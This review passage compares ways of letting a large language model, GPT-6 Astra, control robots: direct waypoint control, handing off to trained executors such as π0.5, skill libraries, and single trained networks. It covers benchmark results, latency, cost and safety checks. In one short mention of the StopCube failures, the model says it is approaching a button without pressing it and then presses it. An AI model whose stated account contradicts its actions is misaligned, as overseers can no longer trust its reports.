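A language model with access to a capable network may still not use it well. On two RoboCasa tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra failed all ten both with and without π0.5's help. Yao and colleagues traced similar losses to the handovers. GPT-6 Astra often gave control to the trained network on tasks that the network rarely completes. The network kept following the original instruction because the interface had no way to pass it a subgoal. When GPT-6 Astra took control back, it often failed to maintain the robot's grip, so the robot dropped the object. Better interfaces could fix the last two problems without changing either model.

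Neither model could reliably handle the most precise work. On its own, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11.3% of EBench's high-precision tasks, and letting it call a trained network didn't solve them.

### The case for separate modules

Speed is still the strongest reason to keep a fast executor. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 28 minutes per RoboDojo episode, over ten times as long as a family of trained networks took. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that a BMW loading line allows 37 seconds per part. That is enough time for about two calls to GPT-6 Astra at the speed measured on RoboMME.

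Even short delays matter when objects are moving. *VLALagBench* (2026) tested VLAs with targets moving at 10 cm per second and a delay of 200 milliseconds. In one task, π0.5 succeeded 48.5% of the time when the robot waited for each new batch of movements, and 81.5% when it kept moving while the network computed. GPT-6 Astra's delays are closer to a hundred times as long. In a simulated kitchen that didn't pause for the model, it correctly decided to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for another 90 seconds and the egg charred. When nothing on the tabletop is moving, slowness mostly makes tasks longer and more expensive. The argument for a separate executor would weaken if general-purpose models became much faster, but even a one-second delay would be too long to catch a slipping mug.

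A separate executor saves money only if the planner can let it run for a while without reviewing its actions. The Galbot team's review system used 45% fewer tokens than direct control on RoboDojo while succeeding almost twice as often, and it used less than half as many tokens per success on EBench. In the twelve-benchmark study, however, reviewing every movement tripled the number of tokens. On RoboCasa, the combined system made 13% more requests than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

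Direct control is cheap in some settings and very expensive in others. An episode cost about 39 cents on RoboMME. In *JustRUA*, an episode cost at least $12.53 with the best version of the software, which resends a long history at every step. Huxiu reports that putting a pen in a holder once took four hours and cost $55.

Readable plans are a weaker argument for a separate executor than they were in 2025. A model that sets waypoints also writes text, often giving a reason for each waypoint, and a program can check the coordinates. A person can still check a plan such as `pick(mug)`, `place(mug, shelf)` much faster than a list of hand poses, and a model's movements may not match its explanations. In the StopCube failures, the model wrote that it was moving closer to the button without pressing it yet, and then pressed it. But separating the planner from the executor doesn't make a VLA's movements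 readable.

Safety limits need to be enforced outside the model, but they don't have to be enforced by a skill library or a trained executor. Xu and colleagues' route check, for example, worked directly on GPT-6 Astra's waypoints. Every movement needs to pass through the check, including those from a trained network if there is one. Zhou and colleagues' controller rejected movements that broke the joint limits, but it didn't check for collisions, and the robot knocked over a shelf. In the tests on eight robots, one robot hand stalled under load during repeated grasps. Its only protection was a temperature limit of 62 °C that GPT-6 Astra had set for itself. The attempt stopped when the hand reached that limit, but a fixed limit in the hand's own controller would be safer.

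### The case against them

Every link between modules can lose information. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested this on a real two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When GPT-6 Astra chose ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of the trials on an easy test with one object and one container. When it worked from camera images and controlled the movement itself, it succeeded in 90% of the trials on a harder test with three objects and two containers. A conventional program that GPT-6 Astra wrote to find objects and plan paths succeeded in 30% of the trials on the harder test. The program usually found the right object but failed on unusual shapes, such as clamps, that its code hadn't allowed for. Each test had only 20 scenes.

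Much of that gap may come from the text descriptions. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a set of named skills but let it keep its camera images, it scored 34.6, compared with 38.0 with plain waypoints. A difference that small on 111 episodes shows at most that the named skills didn't help. It suggests that a skill library does little harm if the planner can still see the scene, but that the strongest models may no longer gain much from one on tasks like these.

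A fixed library also rules out behaviour that nobody planned for. One of the eight robots had to put a flower in a vase, but the hand holding the stem blocked its own camera's view of the opening. GPT-6 Astra moved the other arm until its camera could see the vase, then inserted the flower. The model failed on a robot with only one arm. Few libraries would include a skill for using a spare arm to position a camera, and recordings of people operating robots rarely show it, because the operators can see the scene directly.

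Ready-made skills can still make up for abilities the model lacks. On a robot with dexterous hands, GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts to grasp a toy when it controlled the fingers itself, but succeeded in all three when it used grasping routines written by a person. The best interface may therefore give the model ready-made routines for the fingers and let it choose freely where to move the hand.

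The remaining objection, that a planner and an executor learn from different data, is the best supported of the three. It explains why adding π0.5 lowered GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar RoboCasa combinations, and it fits the earlier finding that a VLA can become almost useless to a planner after further training on a narrow set of instructions. But it applies only to poorly matched executors. A motion planner avoids the problem because it has no training data, and it was enough for most of RoboMME.

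### One trained network for everything

A third option is to train one VLA to do the whole job, without a large general-purpose model. This avoids handovers between models. The VLA can run fast enough to control movement, and a small one can run on the robot. Training can also teach it contact and finger movements that GPT-6 Astra handles badly.

On familiar tasks, a single network can nearly match a combined system. The best single network on EBench, a world action model called OpenWAM-α, succeeded 55.3% of the time without any calls to GPT-6 Astra, compared with 56.0% for the best combined system. On a set of tabletop tasks for a humanoid with dexterous hands, OpenWAM-α succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 19.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

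A trained executor needs a lot of robot data and can fail on tasks outside that data. On new combinations of kitchen skills, π0.5 succeeded 4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 56%. When Yao and colleagues tried an instruction that combined familiar skills in a new way, both trained networks they compared failed, but GPT-6 Astra completed it. On RoboMME, the best trained system on the public leaderboard succeeded 60.8% of the time, and a version trained on nine times as many recordings reached 75.5%.

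Trained networks may become more flexible by using demonstrations at run time, as GPT-6 Astra does. In the *VICTR* pilot, demonstrations helped π0.5 more than they helped GPT-6 Astra, which identified the right objects and their roles without them. *VICTR* suggests that GPT-6 Astra might learn more from its own earlier attempts.

Robotics researchers disagree about which kind of model will become dominant. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that a single large model could plausibly become very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that models like GPT-6 Astra will take over completely, because they react too slowly to sudden changes. They are also far too large to run on a robot, so a robot that depends on one would probably still need a small local model in case its internet connection fails.
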